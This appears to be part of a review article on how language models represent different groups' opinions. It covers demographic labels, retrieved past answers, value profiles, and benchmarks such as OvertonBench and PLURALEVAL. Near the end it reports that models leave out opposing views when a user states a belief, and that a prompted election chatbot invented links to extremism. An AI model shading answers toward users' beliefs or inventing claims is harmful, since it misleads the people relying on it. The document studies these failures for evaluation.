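| Bare label | "Answer as a 38-year-old evangelical mother from Tennessee." |
| Past answers | "She attends services weekly. She trusts public schools 'not very much'." |
| Value profile | "She puts family before institutions and thinks parents should teach morals." |
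| Summaries of similar people | Value profiles of three other evangelical mothers of about her age |

In most of these experiments, the model picks one option from a list on behalf of one person or group. The experiments are closely related to retrieval-augmented prompting, but only some use retrieval, and none has the model write a single answer that sets out several groups' views.

### What the label achieves alone

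*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models matched the groups poorly, even when the researchers told a model which group to answer for. The groups they matched worst included people over 65 and widowed people. Several later tests use the paper's dataset, OpinionQA.

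Newer models also respond unevenly to labels. Mahbub and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, write replies to politically sensitive questions on behalf of American parties, and a language model scored from 0 to 5 how well each reply represented the party's supporters. With only the label in the prompt, the replies scored 4.75 for Democrats, 3.82 for Independents and 2.80 for Republicans. Adding examples chosen for coherence raised the Republican score to 3.88 and hardly changed the Democratic one. Other models wrote the examples, and Llama itself classified them as typical of the party or not. No Republicans contributed, so the label alone had left some of the model's knowledge of Republicans unused.

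Accuracy also varies with the country label. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of people from 14 countries and compared its predicted answers with the World Values Survey. On a 100-point scale based on the Wasserstein distance, the predictions were on average 3.4 points closer to the survey for six richer countries, including Germany and Japan, than for the other eight, including Egypt, India and Nigeria.

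### Past answers

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, tested whether a model predicts a person's opinions better from their earlier answers than from a group label. They sampled 100 OpinionQA respondents for each of 15 topics, set aside a fifth of each person's answers for use in the prompt, and had GPT-3 predict the rest. An embedding model ranked the person's stored answers by similarity to each new question, so the method is retrieval-augmented prompting for an individual.

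| In the prompt | Exact answer predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| Three most similar past answers | 51% |
| Eight most similar past answers | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and all stored answers (up to 16) | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight most similar answers | 54% |

Prompts with three relevant answers did better than prompts with eight demographic facts plus party and ideology. Adding the labels to a prompt that already held eight answers gained two points, while adding the answers to a prompt with the labels gained seven. Supplying only the relevant answers did three points better than supplying all of them.

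Hwang and colleagues illustrate why with two Asian women, both political independents. One thinks violence in video games contributes a fair amount to gun violence, and the other thinks it contributes little. Across the dataset, people with identical demographics agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.4 to 0.5. Hwang and colleagues also report that, among pairs of people who gave the same answer to at least 70% of their shared questions, about 80% had different ideologies. This is a weaker argument, because 80% of randomly chosen pairs would also differ if people were spread evenly over five ideological categories.

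Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, chose relevant past answers by which beliefs occur together in the same people, rather than by similar wording. They used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements from "certainly false" (−3) to "certainly true" (+3), with no neutral option. A factor analysis had sorted the statements into nine clusters, or *belief networks*. A person's rating of one statement helps predict their ratings of others in the same cluster, while ratings in different clusters are nearly independent. One cluster covers ghosts and other supernatural claims, and another covers partisan issues such as gun control.

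For each cluster, Chuang and colleagues prompted the model with a person's rating of the most central statement and had it predict that person's ratings of the rest. The table gives the average error in scale points, so lower is better.

| In the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
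| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| One related belief | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| Demographics and an unrelated belief | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Demographics and a related belief | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

Demographics, including political leaning, made two of the four models slightly worse. One related belief helped every model at least as much as the whole demographic description, though the two were practically equal for Llama. An unrelated belief hardly helped, and it made Llama worse.

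The gain depended heavily on the subject. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding a related belief to the demographics cut the error on supernatural claims from 2.58 to 1.26, but on partisan issues only from 1.41 to 1.34. The averages therefore overstate the gain for political questions. Still, the result suggests a retrieval metric based on which answers tend to come from the same people, which none of the earlier experiments used. For a question about school prayer, cosine similarity might select a parent's view of school uniforms, because both concern schools, while this metric might select her view of church tax exemptions. Computing it requires a survey of the same population.

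### Written value profiles

Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), treats writing a *value profile* as compression. One step turns a rater's judgments into text, and another predicts the judgments from that text. If the text omits something important, the predictions get worse.

The profiles preserved more than 70% of the predictive information in the original judgments. If seeing the judgments removes ten units of prediction error, seeing the profile removes more than seven. The profile loses some information, but people can read and edit it. The evangelical mother could object to "puts family before institutions" and replace it, which is harder to do with 40 separate ratings.

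Sorensen also sorted raters into a fixed number of clusters by their profiles. These clusters predicted judgments far better than demographic groupings of the same size, which is good evidence that people who judge alike often don't share an age or an education. But Wu and Bodhwani caution that a cluster that predicts well need not correspond to any community. They recommend checking whether the clusters reappear when the sample changes, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they improve on predictions made from a few of the person's past answers. A designer also has to run a survey to find out how many people in a state belong to "cluster 3", but can look up how many are evangelicals.

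Adams and colleagues don't use group names. Instead, they set a target score for each of several values, such as care, loyalty and authority. For each value, the model scores the possible responses using five scored examples, which are retrieved by similarity to the question and selected so that every score level appears. A program then picks the response whose scores are closest to the target. To represent evangelical parents this way, a designer would still have to get the target scores from actual parents.

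### ValuesRAG and summaries of similar people

Past answers and value profiles both require data about the individual. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) instead uses data about other people who resemble that individual. Its data comes from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, which has 97,221 respondents, 259 questions about values and 31 about demographics.

A language model reads each respondent's answers to 207 of the value questions, summarises them by topic, and condenses the summaries into one paragraph. It writes a separate paragraph about the respondent's demographics, such as country, age, education, class and religion. To predict an answer for a new person, the system computes an embedding of that person's demographic paragraph and retrieves the 100 respondents whose demographic paragraphs are most similar. A reranking model compares each candidate with the new person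 more closely, and the best three go into the prompt. The prompt instructs the model to decide which of them most resemble the new person, infer from their values how that person would respond, and choose an option.

Seo and colleagues tested this on six other surveys with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. They reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement by splitting the scale at its midpoint. The baselines were the question alone, five randomly chosen examples, the person's demographic paragraph, and that paragraph with five examples. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. All rows except the last are for GPT-4o mini.

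| Survey | Question alone | Examples | Demographics | Demographics and examples | ValuesRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 55.7 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| United States | 60.3 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 72.9 | 77.8 |
| China | 40.2 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| India | 61.1 | 58.0 | 61.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Latin America | 42.0 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| Africa | 39.2 | 42.6 | 55.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 |
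| Average | 49.7 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
| Average, Gemini | 51.1 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 59.8 |

With GPT-4o mini, ValuesRAG significantly outperformed every baseline on all six surveys. With Gemini, it did so on four, and the demographic paragraph alone did slightly better on the Latin American survey. Adding the demographic label to the question raised scores by an average of 7.9 points with GPT-4o mini and 5.4 with Gemini. Adding the summaries of similar people raised them by a further 4.3 and 3.2 points.

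These accuracies look less impressive compared with random guessing, which would be right half the time on a two-way score. Without information about the person, GPT-4o mini scored below 50% on three surveys, and in Latin America even ValuesRAG scored only 50.3%. Always predicting the more common answer to each question would score at least 50%, and often much more, but the baselines don't include this method.

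The number of summaries made little difference. With one, three, five and ten summaries, GPT-4o mini averaged 60.8%, 62.0%, 61.7% and 60.7%, and Gemini averaged 58.8%, 59.8%, 59.6% and 59.2%. Seo and colleagues attribute the decline after three to less relevant profiles. In the American survey, GPT-4o mini scored 73.8% with ten summaries, below the 75.6% it scored with the demographic paragraph and no retrieval. Seo and colleagues chose three after seeing results on the same six surveys, so the main figures slightly favour their method.

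The more basic limitation is that ValuesRAG searches for and reranks profiles using only demographics, so a person gets the same three profiles for a question about corruption and one about divorce. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to predict a 63-year-old Presbyterian's view of premarital sex. The profiles retrieved for him come from other white American men in their sixties. They list values such as family, tolerance and moderate or progressive politics, but nothing about sexual morality. If the survey had asked those men about premarital sex, a search that also matched the question could have retrieved their answers.

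A further test suggests that the summaries lose much of what the answers contained. Seo and colleagues predicted answers to the World Values Survey questions they had held back, using a one-paragraph summary of each respondent's values, drawn from that person's other answers, and no demographics. GPT-4o mini scored 68.9%, barely above the 67.5% it scored from demographics alone, and Gemini scored 65.8% against 65.1%. Hwang and colleagues found that eight raw answers selected for the question beat demographics and ideology by five points. The surveys, models and scoring differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they favour retrieving specific answers over using general summaries.

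It is also unclear how much matching on details such as age and class contributes. Any three people from China, whatever their age or class, will usually answer more like a Chinese respondent than the model does by default. Seo and colleagues didn't compare the retrieved profiles with those of randomly chosen people from the same country, which would settle this.

### How well the examples fit together

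Mahbub and colleagues found that coherent examples worked better than equally accurate but less coherent ones, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Their text reports a gain of roughly eight points, but their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 13 countries, show a gain of 4.7 points over the 67.0% reached with the less coherent examples. The two sets tied at 65.8% in one of the four rounds of testing. With the country label alone, the model scored 63.9%.

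The method also depends on the information about a country that is already in the model. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. For the three countries where the method did worst, Mahbub and colleagues replaced a few of the model's predictions with the real majority answers from the survey, starting with the least certain predictions. Four such corrections raised accuracy for Nigeria by about 33 points, to 70%, while four corrections to randomly chosen questions raised it to only 42%.

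The researchers selected the countries with the lowest scores and reported a single random seed, so some improvement would probably have appeared on a second run anyway. That can't explain the advantage over random questions, although one run per method is weak evidence for how large that advantage is. The result suggests that a designer who can afford only a few survey questions should use them where the model's guesses about the group are least consistent with each other.

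### Broad groups, fine groups and the people in each

A narrow label such as "married Pentecostal fathers in rural Tennessee" can reveal differences that an average over a broad group such as "evangelical parents" hides. But narrower labels divide the same respondents into smaller *cells*, meaning sets of people who share every listed attribute. Luo and colleagues used four attributes with two values each (gender, education, residence and marital status), which makes 16 cells per country. Chile had 1,000 respondents, so an even division would put about 62 in each cell. Adding religion with five categories would reduce that to 12 or 13.

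Luo and colleagues discarded comparisons from their training data if either cell had fewer than ten respondents, but a sample of ten is still noisy. If a group divides evenly on a yes-or-no question, the result of a ten-person sample will differ from a perfect prediction of 50% by 12 points on average. This makes it harder to interpret the fall in Llama's alignment score from 81.3 with one attribute to 80.6 with four. The model may have predicted slightly less accurately from detailed descriptions, or the survey figures may have been noisier because the cells were smaller.

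Wu and Bodhwani advise reporting the size of every cell and comparing broad and fine labels on the same questions. They also suggest *partial pooling*, which moves the estimate for a small cell towards that of the larger group. For instance, if nine of ten Pentecostal fathers favour prayer time and 80% of all evangelical parents do, a pooled estimate might be 83%. Similarly, when a narrow group has written almost nothing on a question, a retrieval system can search the broader group's texts and present them under the broader name.

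The most useful attribute to label depends on the question and the country. In the survey data that Luo and colleagues analysed, economic values differed most by gender in Australia and by urban or rural residence in India. On migration, the largest differences were by education in Australia and again by residence in India. A fixed set of labels will therefore miss the main division on some questions.

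### Who assigns the label, and people who fit several

Even when people describe themselves, as the participants in SPICA's four groups did, researchers may simplify the answers afterwards. Luo and colleagues reduced marital status to "married" and "not married", which groups widowed people with people who have never married. Yet Santurkar and colleagues had found that models reflect widowed people's opinions especially badly. Luo and colleagues concede that their two-way categories don't capture how people identify themselves.

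In other cases, researchers define the group themselves and then assign people to it. For a dataset about preferred reply styles, Mahbub and colleagues sorted written descriptions of users by keywords, so that phrases such as "no fluff" and "to the point" put a user in the "direct, concise, fact-first" group. Such a label may predict which replies a person likes, but people in the group might not recognise it. If a system writes that "secular families think" something, readers will assume that those families call themselves secular.

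Many people also belong to more than one group. A letter from an evangelical mother who teaches at a public school could be labeled both "evangelical parent" and "teacher." If the system takes five texts from each group, her letter can count twice. A designer can give every combination its own label, which leaves few texts under each one, or keep both labels and let each text enter the prompt only once. Keeping both labels lets the system attribute the view to an evangelical teacher, which is more informative than either label alone.

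### Stereotyping and flattening

A label can make a model exaggerate the differences between groups. Luo and colleagues distinguish three errors by comparing an attribute's effect in the survey with its effect on the model's answers. Suppose support for prayer time is ten points higher among rural residents than urban ones. If changing "urban" to "rural" in the prompt raises the model's figure by 25 points, the model is *stereotyping*. A rise of one point is *erasure*, and if the figure falls, the sign has *flipped*.

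Wu and Bodhwani offer a simple measure of whether a label helps:

$$\Delta_g=D(P_0,P_H^g)-D(P_{s=g},P_H^g).$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the distribution of answers in group $g$, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without the label, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution with the label, and $D$ is a distance between distributions. Suppose 80% of evangelical parents favour prayer time, and the model predicts 50% without the label and 100% with it. In total variation distance, $\Delta_g=0.3-0.2=0.1$, so the label helped, even though the model now leaves out the 20% who don't favour it. On a question about homework, the true figure might be 60% for both evangelical and secular parents. If the model already predicts 60% without the label and 40% with it, $\Delta_g$ is −0.2. A designer who tests only questions on which the groups differ won't notice this harm.

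The opposite danger is that the people a model simulates start to sound alike. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) had six small open models answer 31 World Values Survey questions as people from 14 countries. The prompts described each person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They measured *diversity* as the average difference, from 0 to 100, between the answers of two people from different countries. On a question with four ordered options, for example, answers one step apart differ by 33.

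With these detailed labels in the prompt, the models' answers had a diversity of between 17.5 and 31.2, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. Fine-tuning on survey answers raised every model's alignment with the respondents, by up to 11.9 points, but reduced every model's diversity to below 11. On one question about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of the respondents said they trusted them somewhat, while nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

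This diversity score compares people from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model understates differences within a country. The number of answer options used gives some indirect evidence, because it pools respondents from all countries. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 options per question, the models given only labels used 2.1 to 2.7, and the fine-tuned models used 1.1 to 1.7. Although the label-only models gave less varied answers than the respondents, they also chose the most common human answer less often, about 40% of the time compared with 50%. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether retrieved texts would restore the variety.

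Accuracy scores can hide this problem or even reward it. If 60% of a group answers yes, a model that always predicts yes for its members is right 60% of the time. A model that predicts yes for a random 60% of them reproduces the group's split but is right only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. The accuracy figures from Hwang, Seo and Mahbub and their colleagues all have this property. They show which information helps a model guess the most likely answer, but a prompt chosen for accuracy may still leave out the evangelical father who objects to teacher-led prayer.

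### Labels for sampling, texts for content

Demographic labels have the advantage that people outside the project can check them. An auditor can compare the regions and ages of the people who wrote the stored texts with a census, or notice that Pentecostals are missing and ask the designer to recruit some. Survey firms can fill quotas by age or religion, but they can't recruit members of a cluster that exists only in one dataset. Labels also make clear whose answers count as the standard when the system fails a test.

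The case against group labels is that the model has to supply the opinions from its training, which can introduce exaggerated differences between groups. Experiments by Hwang and Chuang and their colleagues show that demographics predict little about an individual once relevant answers are available. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that labels are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and least defensible as a substitute for its members' opinions.

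In retrieval-augmented prompting, the designer can use group labels to collect texts, search each group separately and check which groups are missing, but take the content of the answer from the texts. If the model is called separately for each group, the prompt could even omit the group's name, and the call that merges the answers could add it afterwards. Omitting the name might do little harm, as in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, but that experiment concerned individuals choosing from fixed options. The texts of a belief group will often reveal its name anyway.

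## Tests of whether the written answer keeps the views it was given

Basing an answer on retrieved texts works only if the model reports those texts accurately. Even when a search returns two texts from each side of the school-prayer question, the answer can favour one side or describe a position found in none of the texts.

### How a balanced prompt can yield a one-sided answer

Suppose the prompt contains the four school-prayer texts. The sentences in this table are invented, and each shows a different error.

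| Error | Sentence in the answer | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped view | "The evangelical parents want five quiet minutes each morning." | The father who objects to teacher-led prayer is missing. |
| False consensus | "Both groups want pupils to be free to pray without pressure." | The dispute about the timetable has disappeared. |
| Wrong group | "Secular families don't want a teacher praying with their sons." | An evangelical father wrote this. |
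| Return to the default answer | "Opponents worry about the separation of church and state." | None of the four texts gives this reason. |

The false consensus is the hardest to catch because all four writers might agree with the sentence, which misleads only by omission.

Some texts are also easy to misread. In Text 4, the writer first accepts that a pupil may pray before a test, then opposes a slot for prayer in the timetable. A model that mistakes this concession for her position will count her as a supporter. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of perspectives drawn from arguments, reports that both open and proprietary models misclassify concessions and overestimate how many viewpoints a set of arguments contains.

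### Coverage and validity

Two ratios measure most of these errors. Wu and Bodhwani write $O_H$ for the set of views that people actually hold on a question and $O_M$ for the set of views in the model's answer:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

Suppose people in a town hold four views. Some want five quiet minutes at school, some want to teach prayer at home, some worry about the child who stays seated, and some think pupils can already pray on their own. An answer gives the first and third views and adds a demand for compulsory prayer, which nobody in the town supports. It contains two of the four views, so coverage is $2/4=50\%$. People in the town hold two of its three views, so validity is $2/3\approx67\%$.

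A model can raise coverage just by writing more. An answer that lists ten positions, including all four real ones, has 100% coverage but only 40% validity. Repetition can inflate both scores. If the three-view answer also restates the wish for quiet minutes, and an evaluator mistakenly counts the restatement as a new view, coverage and validity both appear to be 75%. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing paraphrases before counting.

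To test the writing step alone, a designer can replace $O_H$ with the views in the retrieved texts. Suppose the search had found only the letters about quiet minutes and the seated child. The answer would then cover 100% of the views in the prompt but only half the views in the town. A better search would help with the missing views, but a better prompt would not. The invented demand for compulsory prayer, by contrast, is an error in the writing. The hallucinations and coverage errors that Chang and colleagues counted are failures of validity and coverage measured against the retrieved texts.

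Coverage and validity detect a view attributed to the wrong group only if each item in the sets pairs a group with a view. With such pairs, an answer that reports all four school-prayer texts but attributes the father's objection to the secular families has three correct pairs out of four, so both ratios fall from 100% to 75%.

### OvertonBench

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the people who hold a view decide whether a sentence in the answer matches it. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is based on a study of 1,208 Americans, a sample that matched national figures for age, gender, ethnicity and party.

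The 60 questions concern politics and personal values. Each participant got three of them at random and did three things for each:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They rated answers from eight language models, in random order, on how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

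A clustering program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each cluster counted as one viewpoint. The program used only the votes, so it wasn't affected by texts on opposite sides having similar embeddings. An answer covers a viewpoint if the average rating from that viewpoint's cluster is at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

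On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% supported some regulation while affirming the right to bear arms. An answer that covers only these two viewpoints gets a score of $2/6=0.33$ without weights and about 0.66 when each viewpoint is weighted by its share of participants.

| | Viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by size |
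| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An answer that covers one viewpoint (the largest, in the weighted column) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Viewpoints covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |

An answer that covers a single viewpoint scores 0.17, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so the models covered between two and three on average. Only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than an answer that satisfies the largest cluster and nobody else, so the models often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large cluster may disagree about whether an answer represents them. For example, two people who both oppose putting prayer in the school timetable might want to see quite different reasons.

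Small clusters are a weak point in the method. With 1,208 people answering three questions each, a question has about 60 participants, so a viewpoint with a 5% share has three. The average of three people can reach 4 by luck much more easily than the average of thirty. Luck also raises the 0.69 for all models together, because each viewpoint has eight chances to pass.

The ranking of the models is also unstable. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but had the worst weighted score on the 45 questions about values. It had also ranked first in an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 questions. The evidence that every model leaves out many viewpoints is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking.

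All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and none had group texts in its prompt. OvertonBench therefore measures default answers, and its results show how much room retrieval has to improve on them. To test retrieval-augmented prompting directly with this data, a researcher could put statements from half of the participants in the prompt and ask the other half whether the new answers represent them. The test could also examine belief groups separately. The four entries for Overton pluralism in Wu and Bodhwani's classification all concern a population as a whole, so they don't show whether an answer covers the different views among, for example, evangelical parents.

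Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to predict the ratings. They gave it a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other models' answers to the same question, and it predicted the person's rating of a new answer. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from participants' own ratings. A new model can therefore be tested on the same questions without new participants, but a new question still needs them. Results are also comparable only if everyone uses the same judging prompt. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the prompt to suit models trained to give several views at once, and describes its scores as coming from an adjusted setting.

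### More coverage can lower approval

By definition, a model's OvertonScore can't fall when an answer adds a viewpoint without losing any. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that adding one group's perspective may make another group like the answer less, and that long answers are harder to read. For example, a secular parent who feels well represented by an answer might like it less if it also gave equal space to a call for daily prayer.

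The ratings in OvertonBench could in principle reflect some of this, because people rate the whole answer. But they rate whether it represents their view, and a person can feel represented by an answer they find unfair or tedious. A designer who wants users both to feel represented by the answer and to accept it has to ask them about both.

Coverage also differs from apparent neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with people's ratings of the same models' political slant from an earlier study. Models with better coverage tended to look more slanted ($r=-0.41$). This is plausible, since a bland centrist answer may look neutral because it leaves out minority positions, but the correlation comes from only seven models and could easily be chance.

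### PLURALEVAL

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) took the reference views from public discussions instead of a survey. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their evaluation method, PLURALEVAL, splits each comment into single opinions, clusters these across the thread and summarises each cluster. A language model then judges whether an answer expresses each summary. The method uses these judgments to compute recall and precision, which correspond to coverage and validity.

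This needs no new survey for each question, but it brings back the problem of matching. In their replies to peer reviewers, Mundada and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs, half of which the judge had counted as matches. In most of the errors, the judge accepted an opinion on the same topic that differed in substance. Such a judge might accept "Some parents prefer prayer at home" as a match for the father's objection to teachers, and so overstate coverage.

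Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects every model and so doesn't change comparisons between them. This is true only if the models write in similar ways. A vague answer touches on many topics without committing to a view, so it probably gains more from a lenient judge than a precise answer does.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by humans and language models, both by the aspects of a book they discuss (topics) and by how they combine those aspects within a review (perspectives). The models covered far fewer of the human perspectives than of the human topics, which shows why the difference between a topic and a view matters. Giving the model a persona widened its range of topics more than increasing the randomness of its output did.

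The main result from PLURALEVAL is that models covered fewer of the views in a thread, and left out opposing ones in particular, when the prompt stated the user's belief. The belief also distorted their estimates of which views were popular. In one check on personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two opinions had received more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time when the prompt stated a belief.

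The models answered without retrieved texts, so it is unclear how far texts in the prompt would protect against this. But in retrieval-augmented prompting, a parent who writes "As a Christian, I think our school needs prayer time. What do other people say?" may affect the answer twice, first through the wording of the search query and then through the model's tendency to agree. A designer can remove the first sentence before the search, then test whether keeping it in the writing prompt changes the answer.

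Peer reviewers raised two other limitations. One pointed out that the coverage test pooled several answers to the same question, while a user normally reads only one. If one answer supports prayer time and the next opposes it, the test counts both views as covered even though a user who reads one answer sees only one of them. Another reviewer noted that nobody had tested whether people perceive answers with higher scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know all the views in a thread to judge this. OvertonBench avoids that difficulty by asking each person only about their own view.

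### Several values in one instruction

A model may drop views because it is told to do several things at once. *PICACO* (ICML 2026) uses the term *instruction bottleneck* to describe how a model often disregards some values when a single prompt tells it to follow several. It proposes searching automatically for a better-worded instruction, without changing the model's parameters.

The objective is a quantity called *total correlation*. For $K$ values $v_1,\dots,v_K$, together called $V$, a question $x$ and a response $y$, it is

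$$TC(V,y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} I(v_k;y\mid x)-I(V;y\mid x),$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The sum is large when the response reflects each value separately. The subtracted term is meant to limit conflict and redundancy.

The method approximates this in up to ten rounds, using 50 sample questions. In each round, the target model answers the questions under the current instruction. GPT-4o mini scores every response on every value, and responses that merely copy wording from the examples receive a penalty. The method keeps the ten best responses to each question. It then generates new instructions and selects the one that makes the target model most likely to produce responses like those.

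The program adds the logarithms of the value scores, which favours responses with balanced scores. Suppose one response scores 0.9 on tradition and 0.1 on stimulation, and another scores 0.5 on both. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, but adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so the second response ranks higher, with a product of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ compared with $0.9\times0.1=0.09$.

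The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well the responses followed sets of four "Confucian" values, four "liberal" values and eight values for a helpful and harmless assistant.

| Model and instruction | Confucian | Liberal | Helpful and harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, question alone | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| With a plain instruction | 3.31 | 2.73 | 4.08 |
| With the best rival method | 3.71 | 3.04 | 4.29 |
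| With PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, question alone | 3.29 | 2.67 | 3.98 |
| With a plain instruction | 3.16 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| With the best rival method | 3.53 | 3.03 | 4.11 |
| With PICACO | 3.47 | 2.99 | 4.11 |

On both models, the plain instruction made responses less Confucian than no instruction, which supports the idea of a bottleneck. PICACO improved on the plain instruction in every column, though a rival method often did as well or slightly better. The plain instruction worked much better with o4-mini, a reasoning model, than with the two models in the table, so the bottleneck may be less serious in newer models. PICACO still gave the largest gains with o4-mini.

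The paper offers less evidence on conflicting values than its abstract suggests. It later says it mainly targets multiple values that don't conflict, and it covers direct conflicts, such as tradition against hedonism, in a case study of two pairs of values. Some responses also scored high by naming the values without addressing the question, so the researchers adjusted the scores for relevance.

PICACO also has a different goal from a system that reports several groups' views, because it is designed to find one response that satisfies all the values together. In an answer about school prayer, a sentence that satisfies both tradition and independence could be the false consensus the designer wants to avoid. The results are a reason to keep instructions short, or to call the model separately for each group, but they don't show that a model will confuse labelled views it only has to report.

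### Several views in one longer answer

Chatbots seem to report more than one side of a question fairly readily. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared Llama 2 7B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial questions, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. GPT-4 labeled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

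Most of the untrained model's answers took one side, while the trained model's answers mostly presented both and were about eleven times as long. The trained model's five answers to a question were also more alike. Lake and colleagues interpret this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where views are spread over several answers, to Overton pluralism, where they appear together in one. Putting sample answers in the untrained model's prompt moved it in the same direction without further training, which is encouraging for methods that work through the prompt.

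Another test was whether the trained model had lost anything useful. GPT-4 usually rated the untrained model's answers as unhelpful when they contained information that the trained model left out. But a judge of helpfulness may undervalue an unusual opinion, so this result is weaker evidence about minority views than about facts.

These findings are compatible with the low scores in OvertonBench. An answer needs to present only two sides to be labeled "both", but if it covers two of six viewpoints, it scores 0.33 in OvertonBench, not far below the average of 0.39. A model can reliably give a case for and a case against school prayer and still omit the view of the father in text 2. Retrieval is most likely to help with views like his, provided the model doesn't reduce them to the two familiar sides.

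### Checking the order and the labels

The position of a text in the prompt may affect whether the model uses it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reports that models answered factual questions less accurately when the passage they needed was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was at the start or end. This gives designers a reason to check whether a belief group gets less space in the answer when its texts are in the middle of the prompt. It doesn't show that this will happen, because the questions had one correct answer and the models are now old.

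Three small changes to the prompt can expose most of the errors described at the start of this section:

- Reverse the order of the groups. If the secular families get more space whenever they come first, the order is affecting the balance.
- Swap the group labels but leave the texts alone. The attributions in the answer should swap too. If the model still assigns the call for quiet minutes to the evangelical parents, it is relying on what it associates with the name.
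- Remove one text. If the father's objection stays in the answer after text 2 has gone, the model didn't take it from the prompt.

Each test needs several runs per question, because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Making a separate call for each group reduces the first two problems, but the call that merges the answers needs the same checks, because it also receives the positions in a particular order and with particular labels.

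### Election chatbots

Chatbots that explain party programmes to voters are a public use of retrieval-augmented prompting. Their errors are easier to check than those of most other systems because an auditor can compare the chatbot's account with the party's own.

Before the 2025 German federal election, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* compared the answers of two AI voting tools with the parties' stated positions. These positions came from the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education that covers 38 proposals. One tool deviated from the parties' positions in about 25% of cases and the other in more than 50%. Simple manipulations of the prompt also led the less accurate tool to produce made-up links between parties and right-wing extremism.

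These figures are too high for a tool that voters might trust, but they don't measure the writing step alone. A party may answer the questionnaire on a subject that its manifesto never mentions, or state a position more sharply in the questionnaire than in the manifesto. The chatbot can then differ from the party's answer while reporting the manifesto correctly. The search may also have returned the wrong passage, as it sometimes did in Chalkidis's tests.

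An audit could separate these causes by recording the passages retrieved for each answer. If a passage states the party's position and the chatbot reports the opposite, the writing step failed. If the manifesto contains no position, the chatbot should say so, and a guess should count as wrong even when it matches the questionnaire.

The comparison covered only two tools in one election, so it is weak evidence about deployed systems in general, and the models behind such tools have changed since early 2025. It also tested one party's position at a time. A voter who asks how the parties differ on a subject needs an answer that gives several positions and attributes each to the right party. Checking a chatbot's answers against the questionnaire one statement at a time can't show whether it can do this.

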